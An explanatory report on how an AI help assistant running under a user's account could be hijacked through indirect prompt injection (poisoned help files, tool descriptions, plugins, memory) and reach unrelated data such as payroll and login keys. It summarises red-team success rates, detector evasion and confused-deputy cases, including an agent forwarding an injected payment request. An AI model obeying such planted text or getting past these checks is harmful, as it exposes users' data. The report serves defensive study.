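# How a compromised assistant can read or alter other data on its host, and how to prevent it

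## What a help assistant is and what else is on its computer

A help assistant is an AI program that answers questions from a folder of help files. If someone asks how to print address labels, for example, the assistant finds the right file, reads it and writes a reply. An ordinary office computer running the assistant also holds unrelated data, such as salary tables, saved passwords and the keys to company servers. An attacker who gains control of the assistant may be able to read or change that data too. How much the attacker can read or change depends less on the AI than on the operating system's rules for giving programs access, which are mostly decades old.

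### Accounts, processes and permissions

The host is the computer the assistant runs on, including all its files, programs and connections. Its operating system, such as Windows, macOS or Linux, keeps an account for each person who uses the machine. When a person opens a program, the system starts a process, which is one running copy of that program, and links it to the person's account. Windows makes this link with a record called an access token. According to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, every process that runs for a user carries a copy of that user's token, and the system uses it to identify the user whenever the process tries to open a protected file.

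A file permission is a rule about which accounts, or groups of accounts, may read a file and which may change it. Microsoft's *Access Control Overview* for Windows Server 2008 gives the example of a Finance group with Read and Write permission for a file named Payroll.dat. The basic permission check depends on the account, not the program, so any program that a group member starts can read and change Payroll.dat, whether it is a spreadsheet editor or a help assistant.

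In computer security, a *principal* is a person or program on whose behalf an action happens and whose rights should decide whether the system allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the principal "the unit of accountability in a computer system". Checking the account a program runs under is usually a good enough way to identify the principal. When a clerk double-clicks the payroll file, the system sees the clerk's account, and the clerk did want the file open. The check fails when a program runs under the clerk's account but does what somebody else wants.

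In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder also sorted security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification and unauthorized denial of use. The first breaks *confidentiality*, the property that data reaches only those entitled to it. The second breaks *integrity*, the property that only those entitled to change data do so, and only in the ways they intend. Copying a salary list breaks its confidentiality, while replacing an employee's bank account number with a different one breaks its integrity.

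### How the assistant works

The assistant is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. A model in isolation has no side effects and no lasting memory (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Ring-0 by Default*), so it cannot open a file. A conventional program around the model, which developers call a harness, opens the file at the model's request. The actions the harness offers are called tools, such as searching a folder, reading a file or running a command. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, use the programmer Simon Willison's definition of the whole arrangement, which is that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

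*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. A help assistant can work the same way with fewer tools. The harness combines its instructions, a description of the tools and the user's question into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it returns a request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. For the question about address labels, the first round might search the folder for "labels", the second open the most promising file, and the third produce the reply.

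The contents of the help file go into the same prompt as the user's question. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model treats text in a file as an instruction. The assistant also does more than write the reply on the screen. Bolin notes that one turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and that those calls can change the machine. A user who reads only the reply may not know which files the assistant opened to produce it.

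How much the tools can do varies by product. Those in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can do more than most. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Depending on the mode the user picks, Claude Code asks before it edits files or runs commands, or an automatic classifier screens most actions and blocks the risky ones. These checks limit what the assistant does without asking, but they don't reduce the rights of the account it runs under.

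### An office laptop

In an invented example, the office manager of a small firm starts a help assistant on a work laptop, under the account the manager uses for everything else. The assistant's folder holds 400 help files about the firm's printers, phones and expense claims. The same account also holds a payroll spreadsheet, the assistant's own settings, a private login key and a browser profile. The key is a file that proves the manager's identity to the firm's server, so anyone with a copy can log in as the manager. The browser profile contains the browsing history, saved passwords and the cookies that keep websites logged in. The assistant can read and write files and run commands, and nobody has set any further limits.

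| On the laptop | What answering questions requires | What the manager's account allows |
|---|---|---|
| 400 help files | Read | Read, change, delete |
| Payroll spreadsheet | Nothing | Read, change, delete |
| Private login key | Nothing | Read, copy, replace, use to log in to the server |
| Browser profile | Nothing | Read, copy, change |
| Assistant's own settings and memory | Read at the start of a session | Read, change, delete |
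| Other programs | A search tool | Start any program the manager can start |
| Network | A connection to the model, if it runs elsewhere | Contact any address the laptop can reach |
| Operating system files | Only what any program needs in order to run | Read many of them, but change them only with administrator rights |

People probably overlook the settings row, which looks the least interesting. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) counts a file as part of an agent's "self-state" if changing it can influence what the agent later decides, which tools it uses or what it retains. Instructions, memory and configuration all qualify. Claude Code, for example, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory file, whichever comes first, at the start of each session, so a false line near the top carries over into later conversations. Claude Code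 also saves every conversation, including tool results, on the disk as plain text, so the laptop can hold a second copy of a confidential file that the assistant once read for a good reason.

### Reaching the other files without new privileges

*Escalation* here means moving from the data an assistant needs to other data on the host, such as from the first row of the table to the payroll spreadsheet. The security term "privilege escalation" is narrower. It means that a program gains rights its account lacked, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the operating system to act as an administrator. The assistant on the manager's laptop can open the payroll spreadsheet without gaining new rights, because it runs as the manager and the system's rules allow the manager to open the file. A technician who checked the records afterwards might find no refused request and no flaw to patch.

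*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a study of agents on supercomputing clusters, makes the same distinction. It assumes that the agent's access is valid and that the attacker has no administrator access and can only influence what the agent reads or receives. An attack that begins with unauthorized access to the file system would demonstrate an ordinary access-control failure, which needs different fixes.

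The assistant on the laptop has only the office manager's rights, but Li and colleagues write that agents run in effect "at ring 0", the processor mode that operating systems reserve for their own core. Their argument concerns the inside of the agent. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a downloaded file all reach one model, and whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, with no lower level of privilege for untrusted material. Li and colleagues looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found equivalents for 11 and no counterpart for 65, most of which were protections. They accept that approval prompts and sandboxes (limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on a program from outside) narrow the agent's authority at its boundary. For the office manager, the difference between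 full user rights and full machine rights matters little, because nearly everything worth stealing on the laptop belongs to the user.

Hardly anyone intends to give an assistant this much access. *Agentao* (2026), which proposes a more restrictive harness, notes that a user who delegates a task "does not necessarily intend to grant unrestricted authority". The assistant gets this access by default. Alpert (2025), a software engineer, observes that separate user accounts act as a security boundary, but that in practice people do all their work under one. Desktop systems also offer no good way to give an assistant access to everything except the password manager, bank accounts and a few credential files.

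Microsoft has tried giving the agent an account of its own. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview for Windows, off by default, in which each agent runs under a separate account and can get access to six folders of the user's: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In builds from December 2025 the user can allow this always, refuse it, or have Windows ask every time. On the invented laptop this would put the login key and the browser profile out of reach, provided they sit in their usual places outside those folders. If the manager keeps both the help files and the payroll spreadsheet in Documents, though, an agent that gets access to the one gets access to the other. The boundary is real, but it is much wider than the task. (Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced tighter containment, in early preview.)

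Microsoft's advice is blunter for OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people install on their own machines. *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) calls it unsuitable for a standard personal or business workstation and recommends a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, with access only to data that is not sensitive. The manager's laptop is a standard workstation, so under this advice it should not run OpenClaw.

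### The "Show Me" function of Office 2000

Help software with too much authority is older than language models. The help system in Microsoft Office 2000 had a "Show Me" function. A reader following the steps for copying only the formulas in a spreadsheet could click it, and Excel would open the right dialog box. The function used the Office 2000 UA Control, an ActiveX control, which is a piece of software that other programs and web pages can call.

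Such controls run without a sandbox and can take any action the user can, as the security coordination centre CERT/CC explained in *Office 2000 UA Control incorrectly marked safe for scripting* (2000). The barrier between a control and a stranger's web page was a "safe for scripting" mark. A control's author used the mark to assert that the control limited its own actions and that no intruder could use it to do damage. Browsers let web pages call controls that carried the mark.

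The UA Control was wrongly marked "safe for scripting". On 12 May 2000, Microsoft warned in bulletin MS00-034, *Patch Available for "Office 2000 UA Control" Vulnerability* (2000), that a malicious website could use the control to carry out Office functions on a visitor's computer, including starting Outlook, saving files and switching off Office's protection against hostile macros. CERT/CC added that, under Internet Explorer 5's default settings, the user did not have to open an attachment or confirm anything.

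Users trusted the control because it carried Microsoft's valid signature. However, a signature shows only where code comes from and, as CERT/CC stressed, guarantees neither good intentions nor competence. The browser let web pages script the control because it was marked safe for scripting. The control then followed the calling page's instructions, and no component checked whether that page belonged to Office Help.

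Microsoft replaced the control with a version that lacked the dangerous functions, and so could accurately be marked "safe for scripting", rather than trying to recognise hostile pages. After the update, according to Microsoft's *Update available for Office 2000 UA Control vulnerability*, "Show Me" and the pop-up definitions of terms no longer worked, and Service Release 1a of Office 2000 left the control out altogether. Microsoft had also suggested stricter browser settings for reading email. CERT/CC thought this good advice but insufficient on an unpatched machine, because the settings blocked only some of the routes to the control and did not limit what it could do.

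The UA Control is only partly comparable to a help assistant. It had a fixed set of functions, and one company could delete the bad ones, but an assistant that can run commands has no short list of functions to delete from. The control was also marked safe for scripting by mistake, whereas an assistant that runs with all of its user's rights is usually working as designed.

### What the attacker controls and what the defender can trust

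A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do and what the defender can rely on. From here on, this report uses a severe one, in which the attacker chooses every action the assistant takes, regardless of whether they gained control through a poisoned help file or a malicious extension. The attacker can use all of the assistant's tools and rights, in any order, and knows how the product works and where it keeps its files. The attacker has no other way into the laptop, such as a password or administrator rights. The defender can rely on the operating system to work as documented and on the people who set its rules to be trustworthy.

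Researchers who design defences at this level largely assume that the model can be compromised. Pirch and colleagues treat it as "a completely untrusted component" because they see little prospect of models that reliably resist manipulation. They argue that an agent's protections should hold whatever its model does, just as an operating system should stay secure whatever its users do. Chen and colleagues take the compromise as given and ask what the agent's account then permits. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) assumes that a successful injection can run any code with the agent's privileges, and lists sending out sensitive data and modifying files outside the task among the attacker's goals.

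Trust in people needs more care than trust in software. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor outside the agent, separates the principal, who issues the task, from the operator, who writes the policy. On the laptop the manager is both, so the person who wants a quick answer about labels also decides whether the assistant may run a command. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats the human operator as trusted when accepting an approval, which is a strong assumption when a compromised assistant has prompted the request.

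The rules can also be trusted only while the assistant cannot edit them. Chen and colleagues therefore keep their monitoring, backups and policy enforcement under a different account from the agent's. A rule such as "never open the payroll file" in the assistant's own settings cannot be trusted, because the manager's account can rewrite it, and so the assistant can too.

Full control of the assistant is the worst case, and many real attacks will fail or gain only partial control. Results under this threat model measure how much an attacker can reach after a takeover, but not how often takeovers succeed, which depends on how models handle the text they read.

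## How text in a help file can take over the assistant

An attacker can gain control of the assistant through prompt injection. The injection is *direct* if the assistant's own user types the hostile text, and *indirect* if the text is in something the assistant retrieves. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) gives a document, a tool result, a ticket and a web page as examples of retrieved sources. The office manager has no reason to attack their own laptop, so the danger to the help assistant is indirect injection.

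### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Databases had a similar problem, and programmers found a fix. Suppose a help website has a search box, and the program behind it looks up articles by topic, using commands in a database language called SQL. A carelessly written program pastes whatever the visitor typed into the middle of the SQL command. In an attack called SQL injection, the visitor types more SQL instead of a topic. The database may run it, and the visitor may then be able to read or change everything stored there.

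The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap in it, in effect "find the articles whose topic is ___", and sends the visitor's text separately, as a value for the gap. The database never treats that value as part of the command. A visitor who types a command to delete every article gets an empty list of results, because no article has that topic.

A language model has no such gap. It takes in the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates what is likely to come next, so any part of the prompt can affect the output. The harness can put a heading such as "untrusted document" above the help file, but the heading is only more tokens. The model may have learned to treat text under that heading differently, but there is no guarantee that it will.

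David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, explains why comparing the two attacks misleads people. Security staff who know SQL injection tend to expect prompt injection to have an equivalent of the parameterised query. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, thinks there may never be one, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

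David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. The Office 2000 UA Control was one, and Microsoft could repair it by removing the dangerous functions. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no known repair removes the confusion. Developers can only make an attack less likely and less harmful. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

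Users sometimes want an assistant to follow instructions it finds in data. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of an agent asked to summarise a software bug report. The agent finds that the bug depends on another one and summarises both. The user didn't ask for the second summary but is probably glad to have it. They argue that this differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

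Filtering every instruction out of help files would remove most of their useful content, because they consist largely of instructions. For example, a file on address labels might include instructions to open a menu, choose a label size and perhaps consult another file about the printer. A good assistant passes the first two on to the user and may follow the third itself.

### Who can write what the assistant reads

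The help folder is the most direct route. Any program the manager runs can change the files there. If the firm keeps the folder on a shared drive, every colleague with write permission can edit a file, and so can anyone who steals one of their passwords. Some of the files also came from outside the firm, such as the printer manual, which came from the manufacturer or from whatever website the manager found it on.

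A file can be poisoned by accident. In July 2026 Willison described Håkon Måløy's finding that Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant, could mistake hidden instructions in a source document for part of the user's request, then copy them into the document it was helping to write. A colleague who drafted a help file this way might unknowingly add a poisoned one to the folder. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before the finding became public, but Willison knew of none that covered the whole class of attack.

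If the assistant also looks things up online, the publisher of any page it opens can put text in its prompt, and so can anyone able to post a comment or forum answer there. Checking the page in a browser may not help, because a website can show one version to people and another to AI assistants. A researcher's test attack on Claude, which Willison also described in July, used such a website.

Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. Many assistants connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which whoever runs a tool's server writes the description of what the tool does and how to call it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) warns that an agent cannot tell a malicious MCP server from a legitimate one, and that instructions hidden in a description can make the agent leak data. Because the harness puts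 every description into the prompt, a hostile one could affect the answer about address labels even if the assistant never uses the tool.

A plugin, which some products call a skill or an add-on, can bundle instructions with program code. Its author can add text to the prompt, and so can anyone who takes over the author's account and publishes an update. If the plugin's code runs under the manager's account, the attacker doesn't have to fool the model. Christodorescu and colleagues compare plugins and tool descriptions to the scripts that web pages load from other sites. A browser can usually identify the address a script came from and restrict the script accordingly. Agents have trouble identifying where an instruction came from and have no dependable way to restrict what it can do.

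Stored memory is unusual because the assistant writes it, so anyone whose text the assistant reads may influence what it saves for later sessions. Any program the manager runs can also edit the memory file directly. Chu cites a 2025 attack named MINJA, which planted entries in an agent's memory with a 98.2% success rate, even though the attacker could only send the agent queries. That figure measures how often entries were planted, not whether they caused harm, but a poisoned memory can keep affecting the assistant after someone has deleted the file that caused it.

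### What training, marking and detectors change

Training changes how likely a model is to obey a planted instruction. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to produce injections, and trains its models to resist them while still finishing the legitimate task. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026 about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, as did 3.77% of its indirect attacks. For the next model, the figure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) works out to a 0.21% success rate for indirect attacks. This is a large improvement, but GPT-Red also helped train the model, so an attacker using different methods may succeed more often.

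Even the best training only makes a model likely to refuse unauthorized requests. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a protection built into processors, which works every time: it marks an area of memory as data so that the processor never runs its contents as a program. If a trained model refuses 99% of unauthorized requests, an attacker can search for the 1% it doesn't refuse.

Marking changes only the prompt. For instance, the harness puts tags around the help file to signal that everything between them is data. David C cites Microsoft research that found marking makes injection harder. But marking depends on the model treating tagged text as data. Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, summarised by Willison, found that models cannot reliably use such tags to separate privileged text from untrusted text. The style of a passage influenced the models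 more than its tags did.

An injection detector inspects text on its way to the model. Anthropic runs detectors, which it calls probes, on the results of tool calls and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. Auto mode, now the default setting in Claude Code, pairs the probes with the classifier that screens the assistant's actions, so an attack has to get past both. David C is wary of the crudest detectors, which block a list of known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

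### Success rates measured in 2026

The figures below for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra come from system cards from September 2026, the documents in which developers publish the results of their safety tests. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, supplied the fixed attacks and an automated attacker named Shade. Gray Swan chose the fixed attacks from public competitions, favouring those that worked on several models. The last row comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned.

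| Attack | Model and safeguards | Attempts | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of 1,804 attacks | Fable 5.1, no injection detector | 1 per scenario | 0.1% chance of success | Anthropic |
| Same set | Same | 15 per scenario | 1.0% chance of at least one success | Anthropic |
| Fixed set of 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | 15 per scenario | 8.5% chance of at least one success | OpenAI |
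| Stronger Shade attacker, trained on the test's own coding scenarios | Fable 5.1, no detector | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Same attacker | Fable 5.1 with detector | 200 per scenario | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Attacks on browser use, first developed against an older Claude | Fable 5.1, no safeguards | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | Anthropic |
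| Same attacks | Fable 5.1 in auto mode | 10 per scenario | None | Anthropic |
| 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 720 attempts | None | Willison |

Attacks succeed far more often when the attacker has prepared. On coding tasks, the fixed attacks had a 0.3% chance of getting through to Fable 5.1 in 15 attempts. The stronger Shade attacker, which had practised on the same scenarios used in the test, succeeded more than half the time. Anthropic regards that test as much harsher than real life, where an attacker seldom knows the target's set-up and risks discovery with every failure. That is a fair point about strangers, but it applies less to a colleague with access to the shared help folder, or to anyone who installs the same product at home and practises.

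The detector cut the share of successful attempts from 57% to 13%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded only dropped from 38 to 36. The detector mostly delayed persistent attackers, which is useful if somebody is watching for failed attempts.

Fable 5.1's figures also depend on a second model. When a request triggers its filter for hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened to about 64% of requests in the harsh coding test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so every success came through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, because the filter had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking. Its customers are also exposed to the weaknesses of Opus 4.8.

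The gap between Anthropic's 1.0% and OpenAI's 8.5% calls for some caution because the attacks differed slightly and so did the safeguards. Gray Swan's attacks also tend to work best on the models that competitors originally aimed them at, and Anthropic left those models out of its comparison.

Other tests were not run by developers. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an OpenClaw assistant and try to extract a secret from it, and about 6,000 attempts failed, as Willison reported in June 2026. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. However, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks during long office tasks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other benchmark had successfully attacked. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has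 a commercial interest in finding problems, just as developers have a commercial interest in not finding them.

None of this provides much evidence about stored memory. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that carry over from one session to another.

### From one attempt to many

A low rate for one attempt can become a high rate for many. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

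1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1% and *n* is 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Cutting *p* to 0.1% lowers the figure for 100 attempts to about 10%, but it reaches 63% again after 1,000 attempts.

The same formula helps in interpreting a result of zero. If the true success rate were 0.4%, all 720 attempts would still fail about 6% of the time. An attacker with that success rate would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. So the Trajectory Labs result makes a rate of several percent very unlikely for attacks like those tested, but it isn't enough to distinguish a rate of 0.4% from zero.

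Real attempts are seldom independent, though. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, and then the formula overstates the danger of persistence. Suppose each attempt works 2% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest. The average is 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 43% instead of 63%. VentureBeat reported a real case from the system card of Claude Opus 4.6. When the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Had the attempts been independent, the chance would have passed 78.6% at the eighth. (In a constrained coding environment the same model withstood all 200 attempts.)

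An attacker who learns from failures improves with each attempt, so a success rate measured on early attempts is too low for later ones. The defender can learn from those failures too. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and the failures may reveal it in time to stop it.

Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same poisoned email to a thousand inboxes. If the assistants reading those inboxes all run the same model with the same settings, the email will tend to work on most of them or on hardly any. Even if the average risk to each firm is small, one good attack could succeed against many firms on the same day.

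### Is a low rate low enough?

Anthropic's product staff argue that these defences can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Willison quotes Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, as saying that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". They compare the defences with human approval, which many products relied on before. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands, missing about one in nine. It is therefore safer for users who would otherwise routinely click "OK".

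Willison accepts that training has made injection much harder, but still advises against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. Weeks after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported getting harmful code past it in about 80% of runs. Strictly speaking, this was not prompt injection, since the model never obeyed a planted instruction. A test that checks only whether the model obeys planted text would therefore miss other ways of misleading it. Rehberger and Willison both conclude that an agent that attackers may target should run in a sandbox.

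David C compares the problem to the history of SQL injection. These attacks began in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites, few of which had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to produce safer habits. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software, and there may be no equivalent of the parameterised query to protect them.

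The two camps disagree more about how much harm a successful injection would do than about how often injections succeed. If an assistant can only read help files and write answers, a successful injection produces a wrong answer about address labels, and a success rate of 1% or even 10% might be tolerable. If it can run commands as the office manager, the same injection can expose the payroll. David C puts the possible harm at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools, and a lower success rate doesn't reduce that harm. It is better to design an assistant with the manager's full rights on the assumption that it will be compromised.

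David C therefore puts more weight on fixed limits outside the model, including designs in which the surrounding system separates instructions from data. David C also cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant that had just opened a stranger's web page would have no rights on the laptop, because the stranger has none, whereas the assistant on the manager's laptop keeps all of the manager's rights.

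## Why access to help files turns into access to everything else

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem after an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. The deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run.

### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. To track which language features people used, the compiler also wrote statistics to a file in SYSX named STAT. Tymshare made this possible by giving the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

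The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file named BILL. One customer learned that name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's license, which covered everything in SYSX, and opened the file. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

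Hardy considers several repairs inside the compiler. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to SYSX and might want output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and programmers might have to update the compiler every time somebody added one. The debugging code was correct when they wrote it and became dangerous when Tymshare granted the license. Somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file to notice the change.

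Tymshare changed the operating system instead. A new system call let a program choose between its own authority and the customer's. If the compiler chose the customer's authority for debugging output, a request to open BILL would fail. This worked for the compiler, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protecting. The rules for opening a file had already grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors".

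Tymshare's repair would work less well for a help assistant. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code served the customer and which served Tymshare, so they could pick the right authority for each. An assistant's model produces every tool call from one mixed prompt, so nobody can mark in advance which calls will serve the office manager and which will serve whoever wrote a help file. If the harness let the model choose the authority for each call, an attacker in control of the model would choose the manager's.

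### Names, capabilities and ambient authority

Hardy's solution is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer would supply one for the debugging file. A customer without a capability for BILL could not pass one to the compiler, and typing the file's name would not work because the compiler would no longer open files by name. University of Texas lecture slides titled *Confused Deputy* mention a similar, familiar mechanism, the file descriptor, which is a handle to one open file.

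Programs on ordinary desktop systems mostly request files by name, as they did on Tymshare's. If the help assistant names the payroll spreadsheet, the system opens it because the manager's account has permission to open it. This is *ambient authority*, which a program uses just by naming a file or action, with no evidence in the request that anyone granted permission for that particular use.

Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters" and could not keep their authority separate. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies this to programming assistants, whose two masters are the person who installed the assistant and whichever remote document or tool description it last retrieved. The assistant runs commands, uses inherited credentials and makes network connections under a single principal.

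Many add-ons inherit the permissions of the program that loads them, as *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) explains. On the manager's laptop, a skill for formatting address labels could read the login key.

Capabilities would not stop every attack of this kind. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks. The definition requires that, for every protected file, either the attacker cannot affect what the program writes there or the attacker could have written the same thing directly.

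Capabilities pass this test when the attacker chooses the file, as with BILL, but can fail it when the program has legitimate access to the file and the attacker supplies the contents. Suppose the help assistant maintains an index of the help folder, and its only write capability is for that index. A poisoned help file could still make it write a false entry there, although the payroll would be safe.

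### Too many rights, or the wrong person's instructions

An AI assistant can become a confused deputy in two different situations, and a repair for one may do nothing for the other.

Sometimes the assistant has more rights than the person asking. Suppose the firm moved the help assistant to a shared computer, still under the manager's account, and let all staff send it questions. A trainee who may not open the payroll spreadsheet asks it for everyone's salary. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal condition for this case. Let *R* be the set of permitted accesses, so that (*x*, *y*) ∈ *R* means that *x* may access *y*. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target and

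(user, target) ∉ *R* and (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

The user is not allowed to access the target, but the agent is, and it does. Checking the user's rights as well as the agent's fixes this. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) extends this check to longer chains. If a person delegates a task to one agent, which passes part of it to another, the second agent gets only the rights that the person and both agents all have. The trainee therefore could not reach the payroll by going through two assistants instead of one.

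The manager's laptop is different because the manager is allowed to open the payroll spreadsheet. The first half of the condition is therefore false, and checking the manager's rights wouldn't stop the assistant from opening the file. Tallam's rule doesn't help either, because the chain contains only the manager and the assistant, and both have access. The problem is that the assistant follows instructions in text written by an outsider. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the problem as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

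Siu and colleagues classify the laptop case as indirect prompt injection and reserve "confused deputy" for cases like the trainee's. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the term in a way that can cover both. Someone who lacks a privilege sends a request to a deputy that has it, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. At Tymshare, that person was the customer. On the laptop, it is whoever wrote the poisoned help file, if text in a file counts as a request. This definition seems more useful here because it identifies the person whose rights nobody checked.

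A company with several connected agents can quickly lose track of the person who made the original request. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The service can identify the program that called it, but it has no way to detect that an email caused the call.

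### Intersecting the rights of everyone involved

The rule that David C cites would lower a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing. A prompt usually contains text from several people, though. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, a design for a check outside the model, state the rule for any number of them. Let *D*(*a*) be the set of principals whose text influenced an action *a*, and let *P*(*u*, *a*) mean that principal *u* may perform *a*. The system allows *a* only if it knows who is in *D*(*a*), there is at least one principal in it, and

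*P*(*u*, *a*) holds for every *u* in *D*(*a*).

The assistant may then do only what all of these people may do. For example, suppose the manager may edit help files and the payroll, while the trainee may edit only help files. If the manager asks a question and the assistant reads a help file by the trainee, it may still edit help files but not the payroll. This holds whether or not the trainee's file is malicious, so nobody has to check. If the assistant then reads a web page by a stranger with no rights at the firm, it may edit neither, and reading text by more authors cannot restore those rights.

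Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that no fixed rule can guarantee this protection by examining only the user's request and the information the model has. Suppose the manager makes the same request in two sessions and the assistant reads an identical help file in each, but the manager wrote the file in one session and the trainee wrote it in the other. A rule based only on the words must treat both sessions the same way, because the words don't show who wrote the file. It therefore either lets the trainee's text reach the payroll or blocks the manager's.

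Programming languages faced a similar problem with code from different sources. Java and Microsoft's .NET system allowed an action only if all the code in the current chain of function calls had the right to perform it. In *Access Control based on Execution History* (2003), Abadi and Fournet pointed out that this check misses functions that have already finished. If a trusted program calls an untrusted function and then deletes the file that function named, the system doesn't check the untrusted function's rights. They proposed allowing only the rights shared by all the code that had run so far. A help assistant can likewise read a poisoned file in one step and open the payroll several steps later.

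### Where the rule is too strict

The intersection rule would have protected Tymshare's billing records, but it would also have stopped the compiler from collecting statistics, because the statistics depended on the customer's program and the customer had no right to write to STAT. Rajani and colleagues make the same point about a version of the compiler that calculates each customer's bill from the source code. In that version, customers have to influence the billing file without being able to write whatever they like in it.

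Their answer is endorsement, in which a programmer marks a step where outside influence is intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the same kind of exception for AI agents, limited to selected data and a defined purpose. Each exception restores some usefulness, but somebody has to decide that the marked step is safe.

The rule can also block routine office work. In an example from Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in Ben's report. If Ben isn't allowed to change customer records, the system refuses, even though Ava could read the report and type in the status herself.

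An agent can sometimes reduce the risk by finishing a sensitive action before it reads text from somebody with fewer rights. Reordering doesn't help if the action needs information from two people and either of them lacks the right to perform it.

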